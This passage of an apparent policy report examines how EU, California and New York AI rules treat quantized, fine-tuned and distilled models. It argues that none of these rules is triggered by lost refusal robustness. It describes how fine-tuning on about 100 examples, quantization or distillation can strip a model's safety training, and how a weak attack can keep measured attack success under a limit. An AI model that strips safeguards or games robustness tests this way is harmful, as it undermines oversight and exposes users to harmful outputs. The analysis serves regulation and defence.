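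The developer can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise requires, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

To use the clause, the developer must compare the two models on relevant benchmarks and find that the new one does not score noticeably higher. The developer must also be unaware of any difference in the models' abilities, tendencies or safety mitigations that would foreseeably raise the risk.

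Most derived models would pass the benchmark condition, because quantization and distillation usually lower capability scores. A loss of refusal matters only under the second condition, and only if the developer knows about it. A developer could miss such a loss, since some of Kadadekar's quantized models kept their text quality while their refusal rates collapsed. A developer who relies on the clause therefore has good reason to attack the variant first. Without that test, the developer may know of no difference only because nobody looked for one.

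### When a modifier becomes a provider

The clause concerns companies that release their own models. A company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of a new one and take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for when this happens, which is when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

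If the original model was trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model of this kind on 100 million tokens would take about 4.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than 1/200,000 of the threshold. Post-training quantization also takes little computation.

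Crossing the threshold is a reasonable sign that a modifier has added substantial new capability. But the threshold barely measures robustness, since fine-tuning on 100 examples removed most refusals in experiments by Guo, Chen and colleagues. A modifier can therefore undo the original developer's safety training while staying far below the threshold for becoming a provider.

### California's "substantially modified" models

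California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.

A developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the developer may also publish the report when it deploys the model.

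SB 53 sets no compute figure for a *substantial* modification, so it is unclear whether many variants qualify. Rounding a frontier model to 4 bits changes nearly every stored weight but is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. If the rounded model refuses half as often as before, its behaviour has changed substantially by any ordinary meaning of the word. But the developer would have to test refusal to discover the change, and the duty to report depends on the result.

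Developers have to disclose little about robustness in the report itself. According to the law firm ZwillGen, every frontier developer must include, among other items, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer could meet these requirements without publishing an attack success rate for the variant.

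SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to Mayer Brown, the framework has to explain how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, whether they use outside evaluators and how they secure unreleased weights. If a developer commits in its framework to jailbreak tests for every release, it has to run them.

### New York drops distillation

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). It defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

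The final version no longer does this. The amendment removed the distillation clause and a separate cost threshold, which brought the definition close to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From then on, New York will cover a distilled model only if the model itself meets the definition of a frontier model.

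Few small students will. Take the 40-billion-parameter parent and 3-billion-parameter student from the previous section's invented example, and suppose that the student trains on ten trillion tokens. Its training takes about

$$6\times(3\times10^{9})\times10^{13}=1.8\times10^{23}$$

operations. Running the parent over the same text to produce its token probabilities takes two operations per parameter per token, or another 8 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The total is about 10<sup>24</sup>, a hundredth of the New York and California threshold and a tenth of the EU's.

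The original clause might not have covered this student either. If a processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10<sup>24</sup> operations cost about $1.4 million. The clause would have mattered most for large students that come close to their teachers in ability. Removing it does reduce coverage of those models, because distillation can transfer ability with much less computation than training the teacher took.

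A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules under the act. Its first rules may show how New York intends to treat modified versions of models the act already covers.

### Distillation without permission

US developers also object to rivals who train student models on their models' answers without permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, makes this objection in its *Issue Brief* (2026). The brief calls the practice "adversarial distillation", but the image-classifier literature uses that term for something unrelated, training a student model under adversarial attack. According to the brief, models trained on a rival's answers keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of the source model's safety training.

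The brief gives no measurements to support this claim, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. An outsider usually sees only the teacher's text and, according to the brief, tries to copy skills such as mathematics, coding and image analysis. Text that demonstrates these skills contains few refusals, and in tests by Mansurov and colleagues, ordinary text barely transferred triggered refusals. An outsider also cannot copy the filters on the teacher's server.

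The same problem arises when a company distills its own model. DeepSeek owned the R1 teacher, yet the models it distilled from R1 answered many harmful requests even without a jailbreak. A student's robustness therefore depends much more on its training data and any later safety training than on whether its developer had permission to distill the teacher.

Safety reasoning in the training data made two small distilled models in the R1 family much harder to attack. Someone who distils a model without permission could use the same training. They may have less reason to do so, but that is a claim about motives and has to be checked for each model.

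To check whether distillation removed a model's safeguards, an evaluator could attack the suspected student, the model it started from and the source model with equal effort. If the student is as safe as the model it started from, distillation did not remove its safeguards, even if it is much less safe than the source. The source's developer might still object that the student is now more capable but no better protected than before. This complaint is stronger, and it does not depend on how much less often the student refuses requests.

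### Triggers and measurements

None of these rules starts from a measured loss of robustness:

| Rule | What triggers it | Would a loss of refusal trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's capability levels | What the model is able to do | No |
| EU Code, full process instead of reduced duties | Higher benchmark scores, or a known difference that raises risk | Only if the developer finds it |
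| Commission guidelines on modifiers | Computation used for the modification | No |
| SB 53, new transparency report | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Possibly, if the change counts as substantial |
| RAISE Act, definition of a frontier model | Computation used for training | No |

Compute and capability have practical advantages over robustness as triggers. Before running any test, a developer knows roughly how much compute it used, and a regulator can check that figure against hardware records. An attack success rate depends on the attack, the judge and the template, so a developer could stay under a legal limit by choosing a weak attack. A rule based on robustness would have to specify the test in detail and update it as attacks improve.

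A rule with no fixed limit could require developers to run the same attacks on the parent model and on the exact file they ship, then publish both results. The side-by-side tables for GPT-5.6 and Haiku 5.5 already come close to this for models that run on the companies' own servers. Such a rule would be most useful for the invented company's phone model, because it runs without filters and its training falls below all three compute thresholds. When the first version failed the adaptive search, only the company's own release limit prevented its release.
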